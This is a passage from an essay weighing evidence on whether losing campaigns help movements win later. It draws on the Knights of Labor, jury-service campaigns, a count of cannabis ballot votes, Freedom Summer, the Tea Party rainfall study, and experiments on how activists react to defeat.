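Maine's organizers also had to decide whether to seek a ballot vote before 2012. "We'd never gone to the ballot on our own volition," Marc Solomon, Freedom to Marry's national campaign director, wrote in a memoir quoted by the Sun Journal. Some donors thought it was too soon. The coalition spent months checking the campaign plan before going ahead, according to an opinion article in The Advocate (2012). By then it could no longer count on the legislature, because Republicans had won control of the state government in 2010.

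## Comparisons that include campaigns which never recovered

In the autumn of 1915, men in New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts voted against women's suffrage. New York's suffragists tried again two years later and won. The other three states never approved suffrage at the polls, and women there got the full vote only with the Nineteenth Amendment in 1920. New Jersey and Pennsylvania did not allow a second vote on the question for five years. Only one of the four defeats was followed by a win at the polls, so a history of the New York campaign alone would make such defeats seem more likely to lead to wins than they were.

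The smoking, sodomy-law and marriage campaigns also won in the end, so using them to estimate how often defeats lead to wins would introduce survivorship bias. An unbiased estimate requires a list of defeats compiled without regard to what came later. Researchers have seldom made such a list, although failure is common. Voss (1996), in *The collapse of a social movement*, cites William Gamson's finding that over half of a representative sample of American movement organizations had failed partly or completely.

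### The Knights of Labor

Kim Voss, a sociologist at Berkeley, has studied the failure of the Knights of Labor more closely than any other. The Knights were a nineteenth-century American union that admitted less-skilled workers as well as craftsmen. According to *Positive feedback in collective mobilization* (Biggs 2003), hundreds of thousands of people joined unions in the first months of 1886, and the Knights briefly became the largest labor organization in the world. That May, more than 200,000 workers went on strike for shorter hours, and many others got shorter hours without striking.

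Employers made concessions at first, then fought back and broke the unions in their workplaces. By the end of the year the Knights had lost their reputation and split into factions. *Brotherhood from a Distance*, a history of the order's branches abroad, says they had lost their influence by the mid-1890s. In 1917 the few surviving members closed the order and left its property in a leaky shed behind an office in Washington.

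American labor had not looked especially weak before this. Voss points out that the American, English and French movements all began among skilled craftsmen in the 1830s and started admitting less-skilled workers in the last quarter of the century. Britain had its own surge of strikes and new union members in 1889 and 1890. British employers fought back too, and the new unions shrank, but several survived and grew again before the First World War.

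Voss attributes the difference partly to what she calls "fortifying myths". *Narrating political opportunities* (De Moor and Wahlström, 2019) summarizes these as beliefs that make activists less inclined to despair or blame themselves after a setback. A fortifying myth is an account of a loss, which may be true, that gives members a reason to stay. British socialists, for example, expected many defeats on the way to a new society, so a lost strike did not discredit their plan. The Knights had grown on the expectation that united workers would win, and had no comparable account of why they had lost or why they should continue.

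Biggs's research suggests why this could matter so much for a movement that had grown so fast. People are more willing to join a risky protest when they see that others have joined, and more hopeful when others have won. The process can also run in reverse, as news of a failed strike lowers hopes elsewhere and each person who leaves makes it riskier for the rest to stay. A convincing explanation of the defeat could slow such a decline.

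But Voss also offers a rival explanation, in which the Knights' beliefs matter much less. She told Adereth, in *An interview with Kim Voss*, that American employers were richer than those in many other countries and usually had the state's support. The British and French governments sometimes pressed employers to make concessions. When the American government intervened, it always took the employers' side until the New Deal of the 1930s, and in 1886 it sent soldiers against strikers. A better story might have kept more members loyal, but the union still could not have won.

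Comparing two countries cannot separate these explanations, because British unions had both the more useful story and the less hostile state. Comparing branches of the Knights within one state is more informative, since they shared national leaders and ideas but faced different employers. For *Disposition Is Not Action* (1992), Voss collected data on 203 local branches in New Jersey between 1879 and 1895, including those that closed. She concludes more broadly that the Knights lost because organized employers were strong, not because the order itself was weak.

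The New Jersey records do not show when every branch closed. Where the closure was missing, Voss used the last mention of the branch she could find, so some branches may have lasted longer than her data suggest. She also had no figures on the ethnic makeup of each branch, which another historian had linked to the Knights' failure in Detroit. And because the data cover how long branches lasted, they cannot show why so few workers founded new ones afterward, when a fortifying myth should have helped most.

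Even so, the employers' strength seems to be the better supported explanation for the collapse itself, while fortifying myths may explain more about why no recovery followed. The difference matters a great deal in practice to a group that has just lost, because it can change how it explains the defeat to its members much more easily than how its government treats it.

According to Voss, American labor leaders concluded from the defeat of 1886 that a mass movement could not win, and most of them acted on that belief for generations. The unions that lasted concentrated on skilled workers, and there was no comparable upsurge until the 1930s. The case for losing forward would predict both the deliberate change of strategy and the durable organizations that followed, but the less-skilled workers who had joined the Knights got little from either. Whether the losing side was "better placed to win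 later" therefore depends on whether those workers are counted as part of it.

Voss describes a similar turn in the 1940s. After unions failed to win health care and pensions for everyone, they bargained for benefits for their own members. This worked for a while, but it separated organized workers from other workers, and she considers it a losing strategy in the long run.

### Changing course after a defeat

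Labor leaders adapted after 1886, so it matters which adaptations help. The sociologist Holly McCammon studied women's campaigns for the right to serve on juries, comparing those that adapted well with those that did not. When American women won the vote in 1920, three-quarters of the states still barred them from juries or made it practically impossible for them to serve, so women's groups had to change the law state by state.

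McCammon searched archives in fifteen states and reconstructed each campaign year by year, including long periods when nothing worked. She looked at whether activists noticed a signal from legislators or the public, reconsidered their tactics because of it, and then did something different. If hostile lawmakers claimed that women didn't want to serve on juries, an adaptive movement ran a survey or organized letters to prove them wrong. If appeals to equal citizenship failed to interest some women, it argued that mothers would bring useful experience to cases involving children.

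She then used qualitative comparative analysis, a method that looks for combinations of features that distinguish one group of cases from another. The states took about 22 years on average to change their laws. Wisconsin, California and Vermont took less than ten years, while Colorado, Georgia and Texas took more than thirty. Movements in the faster states had adapted, while those in the slower states had mostly given up for a time or repeated what had already failed.

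The fastest and slowest states are therefore over twenty years apart, but this gap does not measure how much time adaptation saved, because the method identifies patterns rather than estimating an effect in years, and the states differed in many other ways. Georgia and Texas were conservative Southern states where any such campaign would have been hard. That explanation fits Colorado poorly, since its men had approved women's suffrage in 1893.

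The reasoning may also be circular, because a historian who already knows which movement won quickly may find it easier to see its changes of tactics as intelligent. The adaptive movements were also more persistent. When a bill failed, they tried again the next year, which gave them more chances both to learn and to win by luck.

Still, this is some of the best evidence on what makes a defeat useful, because the slow movements also had plenty of defeats to learn from and did not learn. The adaptive movements usually brought together several women's organizations with different strengths, and a few people who belonged to more than one carried information between them. Some had allies among women legislators. The adaptive movements also had internal arguments, which forced leaders to defend their plans. McCammon's findings closely resemble Ganz's on California's farm workers, but they draw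 on more cases and a clearer comparison.

McCammon's study cannot show how often defeated movements never win, because every state eventually admitted women to juries, ending with Mississippi in 1968. It is also unclear whether the pattern still holds. The jury campaigns relied on large membership associations whose members could meet and disagree in person, and groups run by professional staff have since replaced many of those associations. McCammon thinks activists still adapt in the same way, though she calls her evidence anecdotal. She cites young immigrants who lost a fight in Congress in 2010 and then put pressure on President Obama, who needed Latino votes in 2012.

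American climate groups also changed course after their carbon bill failed in Congress in 2010. Jennifer Hadden, a political scientist, interviewed representatives of the major organizations about the following five years. The groups had come to share a story that their old strategy had been defeated, and they used it to justify a new one that put more effort into mobilizing supporters. Hadden credits this change with helping produce record participation, including at the People's Climate March in New York in 2014.

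That is a gain in organizational capacity. But Hadden interviewed major organizations that were still active, so her interviews provide little evidence about any that gave up after 2010. A large march can also have many causes. Her research is more convincing on how the groups interpreted the defeat than on how much it added to their numbers.

A story about a past defeat can also mislead the people who tell it. De Moor and Wahlström followed climate activists as they prepared for the 2015 United Nations summit in Paris, attending 31 meetings and interviewing 31 people. Six years earlier, the movement had presented the Copenhagen summit as the last chance to save the planet. When it failed, many activists stopped working on climate change or turned to local projects. One organizer recalled that the European movement "completely collapsed". Calling a campaign the last chance may attract people,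 but it gives them no reason to continue after a loss, so it works against a fortifying myth.

By 2015 organizers needed only to say "Copenhagen" to argue against relying on the official negotiations. Many of them planned instead to "have the last word" with protests after the talks, and to use the summit to build the movement. McCammon recommends this kind of adaptation. But de Moor and Wahlström found that people who relied on the Copenhagen story tended to overlook new political openings. Few challenged the story, and doing so could make a person look ignorant of the movement's history. The veterans of California's smoking campaigns made a similar mistake when they dismissed the tobacco tax of 1988.

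### A full count of cannabis votes

Votes on legalizing cannabis allow a complete count, because states publish the results whether a measure wins or loses. The following count uses official results and covers every statewide vote since 1972 on legalizing recreational use for adults. It leaves out measures that only allowed medical use or reduced penalties, and Alaska's 1990 vote to make possession a crime again. It stops in early October 2026, before that year's general election.

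Twenty states have held 35 such votes. Supporters lost nineteen of them, in twelve states.

| State | Lost votes, with share in favor | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1972 (33%), 2010 (47%) | Won in 2016 (57%) |
| Oregon | 1986 (26%), 2012 (47%) | Won in 2014 (56%) |
| Alaska | 2000 (41%), 2004 (44%) | Won in 2014 (53%) |
| Nevada | 2002 (39%), 2006 (44%) | Won in 2016 (54%) |
| Colorado | 2006 (41%) | Won in 2012 (55%) |
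| Ohio | 2015 (36%) | Won in 2023 (57%) |
| Arizona | 2016 (49%) | Won in 2020 (60%) |
| North Dakota | 2018 (41%), 2022 (45%), 2024 (47%) | No win |
| Arkansas | 2022 (44%) | No win |
| South Dakota | 2022 (47%), 2024 (44%) | No win since; a court had voided a 2020 win |
| Oklahoma | 2023 (38%) | No win |
| Florida | 2024 (56%, with 60% required) | No win |

Eleven of the nineteen losses, or 58 percent, came before a win in the same state. The seven states that recovered won a median of fourteen years after their first loss and six years after their last. California won 44 years after its first loss, and Oregon won only two years after its last.

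These rates depend heavily on the date of the count. At the end of 2011, supporters had lost all eight votes ever held, which would have suggested that losing did not lead to later wins. By the end of 2020, ten of twelve losses had been followed by a win. Supporters have lost seven more times since then, and none of those losses has been followed by a win yet. Every state where supporters lost a vote up to 2016 has since legalized cannabis, but no state where they lost one from 2018 onward has done so.

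The campaigns that lost recently may need more time. Of the eleven losses up to 2016, only two led to a win within four years and five within eight. But the states still holding votes are more conservative than those that voted earlier, so the earlier record may overstate their chances of winning.

### First attempts and repeat attempts

The more useful comparison is with states that had not lost before. Nine states approved legalization in their first vote:

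- Washington in 2012
- Maine and Massachusetts in 2016
- Michigan in 2018
- Montana, New Jersey and South Dakota in 2020
- Maryland and Missouri in 2022

South Dakota's supreme court struck down its measure the next year because it covered more than one subject.

No campaign won before 2012, so a fair comparison has to start then. From 2012 on, supporters won nine of fifteen first votes (60 percent) and seven of eleven votes in states where they had lost the previous one (64 percent). South Dakota's 2022 vote is in neither group because it followed a win. The median winning share was 56 percent in both groups. With only eleven repeat attempts, one different result would change their success rate by nine points, so the four-point gap is not meaningful.

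Votes held on the same day are easier to compare because national opinion is the same for all of them. In November 2012, Washington approved marijuana legalization at its first attempt, with about the same share of the vote as Colorado, which had lost in 2006. Oregon lost for the second time. Four years later, California and Nevada won after two losses each, Massachusetts and Maine won at their first attempt, and Arizona lost at its first. Over the two days, legalization passed in three of the four states with an earlier loss and in three of the four without one.

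First-time and repeat campaigns won at similar rates, so the count shows no sign that a defeat gave a state's own campaigners an advantage. It cannot test whether defeats helped the national movement. Some of the benefits may have crossed state lines, as they did in the marriage campaigns, and the two groups would win at similar rates whether the early losses had helped everyone or no one.

By the end of 2024, nine more states had legalized recreational cannabis through their legislatures without ever putting it to a statewide vote, which shows that a defeat at the ballot was not a necessary step. But many of those states do not let citizens put their own laws on the ballot, so campaigners there had to go through the legislature.

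### The effect of rising support

The main obstacle to crediting the defeats with later wins is that support for legal cannabis was rising across the country, so a defeat can look like a cause merely because it came first. In Gallup's national polls, support rose from 15 percent in 1972 to 31 percent in 2000, 48 percent in 2012 and 68 percent in 2020. When opinion moves that far, a measure that fails with 41 percent of the vote will probably pass eventually if the state votes again, whatever campaigners learned in between.

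Comparing each state's gain with the national gain, as with Maine's marriage votes, helps a little. California's share rose by about 10 points between 2010 and 2016, while Gallup's national figure rose by 14. Nevada's share rose by 10 points between 2006 and 2016, while the national figure rose by more than 20. Neither state improved faster than the country, although an opposing campaign usually reduces support for a measure.

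Support in Oregon rose nine points in the two years after 2012, compared with about three nationally. Most of the voters were the same, so the campaign probably made a difference. But different organizers ran the second campaign, with a more restrictive measure and far more money. They may have learned from the first group's loss, or they might have written the better measure anyway.

Ohio's first measure failed largely because of its design, not voters' views on cannabis. It would have limited commercial growing to ten sites controlled by the campaign's investors, and many people who favored legalization disliked the monopoly. Another group won in 2023 without that provision. As with California's second smoking measure, the defeat exposed a drafting fault, though critics had pointed out the monopoly well before the vote. Colorado is closer to the pattern that defenders of losing forward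 describe, because Mason Tvert ran the losing campaign in 2006 and helped lead the winning one in 2012. Even there, the share of votes for legalization rose only slightly faster than national support.

The full count does not support a general rule that repeated campaigns gain or lose support, although a reader who looked at only one state might infer one. North and South Dakota are neighbors with similar politics, but their results moved in opposite directions. In North Dakota, support rose with each defeat, from 41 to 45 to 47 percent, while national support hardly changed between 2018 and 2024. From those results alone, a reader could conclude that each campaign had persuaded more voters and that a fourth might win. In South Dakota, support fell from 54 percent in 2020 to 47 and then 44 percent, which could be taken as evidence that repeated votes wear out supporters and train opponents.

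Florida's 2024 legalization measure failed because it needed 60 percent of the vote. It won a larger share than Colorado's did in 2012, but Colorado required only a simple majority. Even if Florida's supporters gained members, money and experience from the loss, they would still need another four points. National support for legalization has also stopped rising, staying between 68 and 70 percent from 2020 to 2024. Campaigns in California and Nevada could lose twice and wait for public support to grow, but those that have lost since 2018 may have to persuade more of their states' voters.

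## Natural experiments on whether taking part has lasting effects

A count of cannabis votes shows how often defeated campaigns later won, but not how those campaigns affected the people who worked on them. That effect is hard to measure because committed people are more likely both to join a campaign and to stay active afterward. If 60 of a campaign's 100 volunteers are still active five years later, the campaign may have trained them, or they might have been active anyway.

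*Predicting the Onset, Evolution, and Postgraduate Impact of College Activism* (2022) reports a six-year survey of a class of college students, in which predisposition strongly predicted who became an activist. Students who were active at the end of college also tended to be active two years later, but predisposition could explain this even if college activism had no effect of its own.

To separate the two explanations, researchers need to compare participants with people who were about as likely to join but stayed out for some unrelated reason. Four studies come close. Three compare more participation with less, and one compares two kinds of losing candidate. None compares a lost campaign with a won one or shows that the people or groups a campaign strengthened went on to change a law.

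### Freedom Summer

In the summer of 1964, civil rights groups brought college students, most of them white Northerners, to Mississippi to register black voters. White supremacists murdered three of the project's workers in June. About 17,000 black residents tried to register, but officials accepted only about 1,600 applications. In August the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, which the organizers had founded, asked the Democratic national convention to seat its delegates in place of the state's all-white delegation. It failed to win those seats and turned down a compromise offer of two.

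The sociologist Doug McAdam studied the project's application forms, which covered 720 people who went to Mississippi and 241 accepted applicants who never arrived. Both groups had volunteered for the same dangerous work, so the no-shows are a much better comparison group than the general public.

McAdam followed up both groups about twenty years later. They had all been politically active before the summer, but the gap between the groups widened afterward. At the follow-up, the volunteers were still the more active group and were more likely to belong to political organizations. Those who had kept in touch with other volunteers were the most active. In a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews, McAdam writes that the summer "laid the groundwork for a nationwide activist network". But the ties may be partly a result of activism, since people who keep going to meetings keep seeing their old friends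 there.

The no-shows chose not to go, which weakens the comparison. The application forms show that the volunteers already belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work and had stronger ties to other participants. Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, a blog review of McAdam's book, mentions only the ties and calls the groups otherwise very similar. McAdam used regression to adjust for such differences, but he could adjust only for those he could measure. An applicant who backed out from fear may have differed from the volunteers in ways the forms did not record.

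The study therefore gives a fairly good estimate of how going to Mississippi affected people who had offered to go. It is weaker evidence about the effects of losing, because the no-shows were on the losing side too. If the convention had seated the Freedom Democrats, the summer might have produced as many lifelong activists, or more.

Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965, the year after Freedom Summer, which probably helped. The volunteers had recorded how officials obstructed black applicants, and lawyers used those records in several lawsuits. That contribution came from the evidence and publicity of 1964, whereas McAdam measured the volunteers' later activism, much of which went to other causes. According to a review in Contretemps, McAdam's book examines how much the summer contributed to the student, antiwar and women's movements.

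McAdam also followed up people accepted by Teach for America, which places graduates as teachers in poor schools. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Civic Impact of Youth Volunteerism* reports his conclusion that the great majority of volunteer experiences have little impact. Few campaigns ask as much of their volunteers as the summer in Mississippi did, and a few weekends of phone calls for a bill that fails are unlikely to change a volunteer's life in the same way.

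### Rain on the Tea Party

Weather allows a cleaner comparison because nobody controls it. On April 15, 2009, the US tax filing deadline, conservatives angry about government spending held more than 500 rallies across the country. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended, and the rallies turned scattered protests into a national movement, the Tea Party.

*Do Political Protests Matter* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) compared 588 counties that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain on the day of the Tea Party rallies of April 15, 2009, with 2,170 drier ones, adjusting for how often it rains in each county in April. The two groups had voted much alike in 2008, but rain cut attendance at the rallies by about half. The drier counties then differed from the rainy ones for at least the next year and a half.

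| Outcome | Effect of a dry day in April 2009 |
|---|---|
| Local organizers listed on Tea Party websites, 2010 | 13% more |
| Share of residents at the April 2010 rallies | 0.065 percentage points higher (average 0.070%) |
| Donations to one Tea Party fund, 2010 | 14% higher |
| Strong support for the movement, October 2010 | 6 points higher (average 12%) |
| Republican share of the House vote, November 2010 | 1.55 points higher |

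The donations were small, about a cent per resident over two years, but the fund was only one of several.

In its first year, the Tea Party mainly tried to stop President Obama's health-care law, but Congress passed it in March 2010. Most of these measurements come after that defeat. The second round of rallies took place only three weeks later, and the places with a strong start still had the stronger local movement, so the capacity they had gained in 2009 survived the loss.

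The health-care law passed for the whole country, so counties that were wet and counties that were dry on the day of the first rally shared the same defeat. Comparing them isolates the effect of a larger first rally, but cannot show whether losing the health-care fight made the movement stronger or weaker. On the 24 votes that a conservative group scored in 2010, representatives from dry districts cast about one more conservative vote than those from wet districts. Republicans also won the House that November, but they did not repeal the law.

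Madestam and colleagues think the effect probably lasted because people met at the rallies, formed groups and persuaded others. They doubt that it lasted simply because large rallies showed politicians what voters already believed. In that case, politicians in wet districts would have learned the same thing from other sources over time, and the difference in voting records should have shrunk, but it was at least as large in 2010 as in 2009. Researchers who interviewed Tea Party activists also found that many local groups began with organizers who had first met at a protest.

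The researchers estimate that each additional protester led to about twelve additional Republican votes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly four to twenty-one, which looks almost too large. The estimate assumes that rain affected votes only by keeping people at home. But newspapers in rainy areas also ran 20 to 25 percent fewer articles on the Tea Party that week, and rain may have made the rallies less inspiring for those who attended. Those effects would inflate the figure per protester, though not the overall difference between wet and dry places.

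Chance is a bigger worry, because rain falls on whole regions at once, so neighboring counties are not independent cases. The researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall from 627 April days between 1980 and 2008, which could not have affected the Tea Party. About 5 percent of those days produced a larger difference in the number of organizers, in either direction, and 9 percent produced a larger difference in the Republican vote. When they combined all the outcomes, the share fell to 3 percent. The evidence that the rallies built the movement is therefore reasonably good, and better than the evidence that they changed votes.

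### Paying students to march in Hong Kong

The rainfall study follows counties, so it cannot show whether the same people came back in 2010 or new ones replaced them. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) followed 849 individual students at a Hong Kong university to study participation in the city's march for democratic rights, held every July 1, the anniversary of the territory's return to China.

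In 2017 the researchers offered a random 45 percent of the students HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the crowd. The task took five minutes but had to be done at the march. Another 20 percent got a similar offer to report on crowding in metro stations a week later, which let the researchers check that the money alone made no difference. The rest got no offer.

In 2017, about 1 percent of the students who did not receive the paid march offer attended, and the offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points. Nobody was paid in 2018, when 2.5 percent of the students without the earlier offer attended, but attendance was still about 5 points higher among those who had received it. This suggests that nearly half of the students who marched in 2017 because of the money marched again because of that experience. Students received the offer at random, so their earlier commitment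 cannot explain the difference.

The researchers also divided the students into 98 groups, mostly by subject and year of study, and varied how many in each group got the offer. In 2017 the offer worked about equally well in every group. A year later the results depended on the students' classmates:

- Where three-quarters of the group had received the offer, those students were about 8 points more likely to march than classmates who had not.
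- Where half had received it, they were about 3 points more likely.
- Where almost nobody else had received it, they were about 3 points less likely, though this may be chance.

A single march therefore had a lasting effect only on students who had enough classmates with the same reason to go. New friendships may explain this. Among students who got the offer, those in groups where at least half got it reported more new or closer friendships with politically active people than those who were almost alone in getting it. Those in the groups with the most offers were also the most likely to follow through on a plan to march. There was little sign that the students' political beliefs had changed.

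The friendship explanation is less certain than the main result. The increase in marching was larger where three-quarters of students had the offer than where half did, but the increase in friendships was not. Students reported their friendships after the 2018 march, so some may have begun there. Only about 40 of the 849 students reported marching in 2018, so the differences between groups depend on a few dozen people.

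Still, the finding fits Han's distinction between organizing and mobilizing, and McAdam's most active volunteers were likewise those who had stayed in touch.

The experiment compares marching with not marching, and the movement neither won nor lost a particular vote between the 2017 and 2018 marches. The march did get smaller. Organizers counted more than 60,000 people in 2017 and 50,000 in 2018, while police counted 14,500 and 9,800, according to the South China Morning Post. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, and the American Economic Association noted that by the time the study appeared, crackdowns had put that year's march in question. In the earlier model's terms, the students' first march raised g, but the government had pushed s, the chance of another attempt, close to zero.

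### Which losing candidates run again

Elections provide evidence on who tries again after a defeat. *The Runner-Up Effect* (Anagol and Fujiwara, 2014) compared candidates who narrowly finished second with candidates who narrowly finished third. Both had lost, and neither got an official advantage in the next election. Their vote totals were so similar that which of them came second was close to chance.

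| Election | Ran again: third | Ran again: second | Won next time: third | Won next time: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors | 30.3% | 39.7% | 9.5% | 17.8% |
| Indian state assemblies | 31.9% | 36.3% | 7.8% | 11.2% |

In Canada's federal elections, runners-up seemed more likely to run again but no more likely to win. Finishing third rather than fourth made no difference in any of the countries.

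Anagol and Fujiwara think the second-placed candidates had an advantage mainly because voters who dislike the winner want to unite behind one challenger, and the runner-up is the obvious choice. In Brazil, polling stations that had favored the third-placed candidate tended to give the runner-up more votes in the next election, which supports this explanation. Skill cannot explain the advantage, because the second-placed candidates had not run better campaigns or learned more from them. In Canada, where the researchers could search newspaper archives, the press gave runners-up no more coverage than third-placed candidates.

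The study isolates the value of looking like the leading challenger, which is a form of political capacity. This may matter to a movement with several rival groups, since donors and allies could unite behind whichever came closest to winning. But some of the runner-up's gain is the third-placed candidate's loss, so the opposition as a whole gains less than the measured effect. Khalil, Oak and Ponnusamy (2024), in *The heterogeneous role of party affiliation in the runner-up effect*, later found a significant advantage only for runners-up without the backing of a major party.

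Economists often use the same method to compare narrow winners with narrow losers and measure the advantage of holding office. But the winners spend the next few years in office and the losers do not, so the comparison is of little use for measuring the lasting effects of a losing campaign.

Most losers in these elections did not run again. Even among Brazilian candidates who barely finished second rather than third, about 60 percent did not run for the same office in the next election.

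## Surveys and experiments on how activists react to losing

Most losing candidates in the runner-up study gave up, but some ran again. Psychologists have found a similar division among ordinary supporters of a cause. Most of their evidence comes from questionnaires, so it tells us more about how people feel after a loss than about what they do next.

### Opponents of same-sex marriage in Australia

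In 2017 Australia held a voluntary postal survey on same-sex marriage. Of those who replied, 61.6 percent were in favor, and Parliament legalized it before the end of the year. Lizzio-Wilson, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *How Collective-Action Failure Shapes Group Heterogeneity and Engagement*, studied 420 supporters and 419 opponents. They questioned both sides four weeks before the result and again on the day it came out, according to a conference summary by Thomas, Louis and McGarty, *What Happens When Opponents or Supporters Experience a Failure?* They questioned the opponents again six weeks later.

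The losing side in Australia wanted to keep the law as it was, unlike most of the campaigners in the earlier case histories, who wanted to change a law and could try again with a new bill or ballot measure. To reverse their loss, the Australian opponents would have had to repeal a law that a large majority had just endorsed.

The researchers used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The winners formed a single group, while the losers split into four:

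- Resigned acceptors disengaged and were the least willing to act again.
- Moderates pulled back somewhat but still cared about the cause.
- Stay-the-course opponents renewed their commitment and favored the same methods as before.
- Innovators renewed their commitment and favored new methods. They were generally more willing than the others to take conventional action, and also readier to justify radical action.

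How strongly people identified with their side before the result, how much they believed it could succeed, and how angry they were helped predict which group they would join. A campaign could therefore ask its volunteers similar questions before a vote to get some idea of who would stay after a loss. Because the groups already differed before the result, the defeat may have revealed differences among the opponents more than it created them.

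The contrast with the winners is hard to interpret because the two sides differed in much more than the result. The opponents might have split after a victory too. The winners had begun to identify less with their movement once they had what they wanted, so a group that loses members after a defeat might have lost some after a win too.

### Experiments with failure

Experiments can separate the effect of losing from other differences between winners and losers. *Failure Leads Protest Movements to Support More Radical Tactics* (Louis, Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues, 2022) combined nine experiments with a total of 1,663 participants, including American opponents of shale gas mining, Australian opponents of mandatory immigration detention, and people on both sides of the abortion debate in Ireland. Each participant read a scenario in which they had taken part in a protest. The researchers randomly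 varied whether the protest used conventional or radical tactics and whether it succeeded or failed.

*New research sheds light on the divergent responses of protesters* (Dolan, 2022) reports that people who read about a failure were more likely to be unhappy about belonging to the group, but also more likely to agree that "we need to redouble our efforts". They were also more willing to take radical action, such as chaining themselves to farming equipment. Participants got better at thinking of new ways to persuade their local government when conventional protests failed, but worse when radical protests failed.

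Louis told Dolan that failure had a small effect on radical intentions, and that the effect varied a good deal between causes. In some causes, failure did not radicalize people at all. Her team could not consistently explain the variation, though she suspected it depended partly on what people had expected and whom they blamed.

These participants had only imagined losing, without having given up weekends for a campaign or seen a colleague lose her job when it ended. It is also easier to tell a researcher that you would chain yourself to a tractor than to do it. The Hong Kong experiment is more convincing on this point because it recorded whether students reported marching a year later.

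Carvacho, González and colleagues (2023), in *When social movements fail or succeed*, used more realistic outcomes. They recruited students in Chile who supported a real movement for free, high-quality college education. Some read a false report that the movement had succeeded, some read a false report that it had failed, and a control group read a neutral report. On a nine-point scale, willingness to join conventional protests averaged 6.33 after the report of success and 6.05 after the other two, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

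The average may have concealed opposite reactions to reading about failure. Students who already took part in the movement became more willing to protest, while those who only sympathized with it became less willing. If this pattern is real, a defeated campaign keeps its core but loses the sympathizers it would recruit from next time. The evidence is weak, though. The pattern was statistically significant for actions such as confronting the police (p = 0.04) but not for conventional protests (p = 0.09).

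In a second experiment, the researchers invented an environmental group and set up tents for it on a Santiago campus. They asked a random half of 169 students to record a short campaign message, and a week later told the students either that the campaign had succeeded or that it had failed. The outcome again had no clear effect on intentions, and students who had recorded the message reacted to the news much like the others. But reading out a slogan is a very small commitment, so this is a poor test of how committed activists respond.

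### Anger and pride among German students

In *Emotional reactions to success and failure of collective action*, Tausch and Becker (2013) studied real outcomes by surveying students who were protesting against tuition fees in Germany. A new center-left government then abolished the fees, but a court ruled that fees were constitutional, so a later government could bring them back. Of the 189 students who had agreed to a second survey, 98 completed it.

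Students who were angrier about the ruling were more willing to protest again, even after the researchers adjusted for the students' earlier willingness. Pride in the abolition of the fees had a less direct effect. Prouder students were more confident that the movement could succeed, and more confident students were more willing to act. Students who identified more strongly with the movement felt more of both emotions.

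This was a mild defeat, because the fees were already gone. Every student also experienced both the win and the loss, so the study cannot show how the loss alone would have affected them. In a later review of their research, Becker and Tausch conclude that whether a movement wins or loses matters less than how its members respond. A study of 98 students who had just won most of what they wanted is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion.

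The review does suggest why some losses demoralize people. People who feel ashamed of a failure tend to withdraw, whereas anger usually involves blaming someone else. Leaders who blame the opposition after a defeat may keep volunteers angry and active, but they also make it easier to avoid the kind of self-criticism that marriage campaigners carried out after Proposition 8.

### Repeated defeats in a simulation

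Researchers cannot put volunteers through years of defeats, so Thomas, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a computer simulation in *Repeated and incontrovertible collective action failure leads to protester disengagement and radicalisation*. They based it partly on the experiments by Louis and her colleagues.

The simulation has 1,000 protesters, who all start out active and using conventional tactics. In each round an authority announces that their protest has succeeded or failed. Protesters can reinterpret a failure as a success, either on their own or because enough of their contacts see it that way. They then become more or less attached to the movement and decide whether to protest again and how. The researchers ran each version twenty times, for 10,000 rounds.

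| | Responsive authority | Unresponsive authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure in each round | 20% | 80% |
| Reinterpreting failure as success | Easy | Hard |
| Inactive, favoring conventional tactics | 48% | Few |
| Inactive, favoring radical tactics | Few | 79% |
| Active, using conventional tactics | 14% | 14% |
| Active, switching between tactics | 31% | Few |

Repeated failure thus produced a population that had mostly stopped protesting but would use radical tactics if it started again. In the versions the researchers tested most fully, active radicals never made up more than 4 percent. The researchers think widespread hidden radicalism could come before a sudden revolution, but the simulation includes no event that could set one off.

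Failure alone did not have this effect. Even when the authority nearly always announced failure, protesters who could easily reinterpret it stayed active and mostly conventional. One example the researchers give is a protester who thinks the action built a movement even though it did not change policy, which is the claim of losing forward. In the simulation, believing this keeps people active whether or not it is true, much as Voss's fortifying myths do. Activists who say a defeat made them stronger may therefore have higher morale even if they have not gained influence.

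The 79 percent figure is not a forecast for any real movement. A round has no fixed length, and the simulation has no opposing movement. The researchers also adapted the rates of change from correlations, which measure how closely two things are related, not how much a person changes after each protest.

The simulation's assumption that favoring radical tactics weakens attachment to the movement has a particularly large effect. At the average settings, the attachment of a protester who favors radical tactics falls by about 11 points out of 100 after a failure, and by about 5 points even after a success. A protester who favors conventional tactics becomes more attached even after a failure. So people leave the simulated movement largely because they have turned to radical tactics, and the evidence that these tactics weaken attachment comes from people who imagined using them.

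Real campaigns have survived long runs of defeats. The more successful campaigns for women on juries reintroduced their bills year after year. Their members also had friends and organizations to keep them involved. The simulation reduces these ties to a network of contacts who share their opinion of the last protest.

### Why people stayed in Extinction Rebellion or left

Extinction Rebellion is a climate group whose members break the law nonviolently to draw attention to the crisis. Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues (2025), in *Remaining in or leaving climate activism*, interviewed 13 current and 13 former members in Sweden in 2022. The current members had been active for 2.5 years on average, and the former members had left after 1.4 years.

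Current and former members both doubted that their protests had much effect, but they judged the protests by different standards. Some former members had joined to help build a mass movement and lost faith when the protests in Sweden stopped growing. Current members tended to count smaller gains, such as greater public awareness, or to expect that change would take many years. One rejected the idea that it would ever be too late to act. Others felt a moral duty to continue whatever the result.

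Doubts about impact were only part of the reason people left. Some never found a role, and others left because of harassment or unresolved conflicts. One former member thought the organization's founders had designed it to attract many people within six months, not to last for years, so it was bad at making decisions and dealing with difficult people. A campaign that expects to disband after a vote can easily have the same weakness, because its organizers see little reason to prepare for later disputes.

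Exhaustion was another common reason for leaving. Former members described an endless list of tasks, guilt about leaving them to others, and trouble finding replacements. Some had expected a short period of intense work. Current members were more likely to see activism as a commitment lasting decades, and so to take breaks. They also valued starting meetings by asking how everyone was, which made it easier to admit being overworked.

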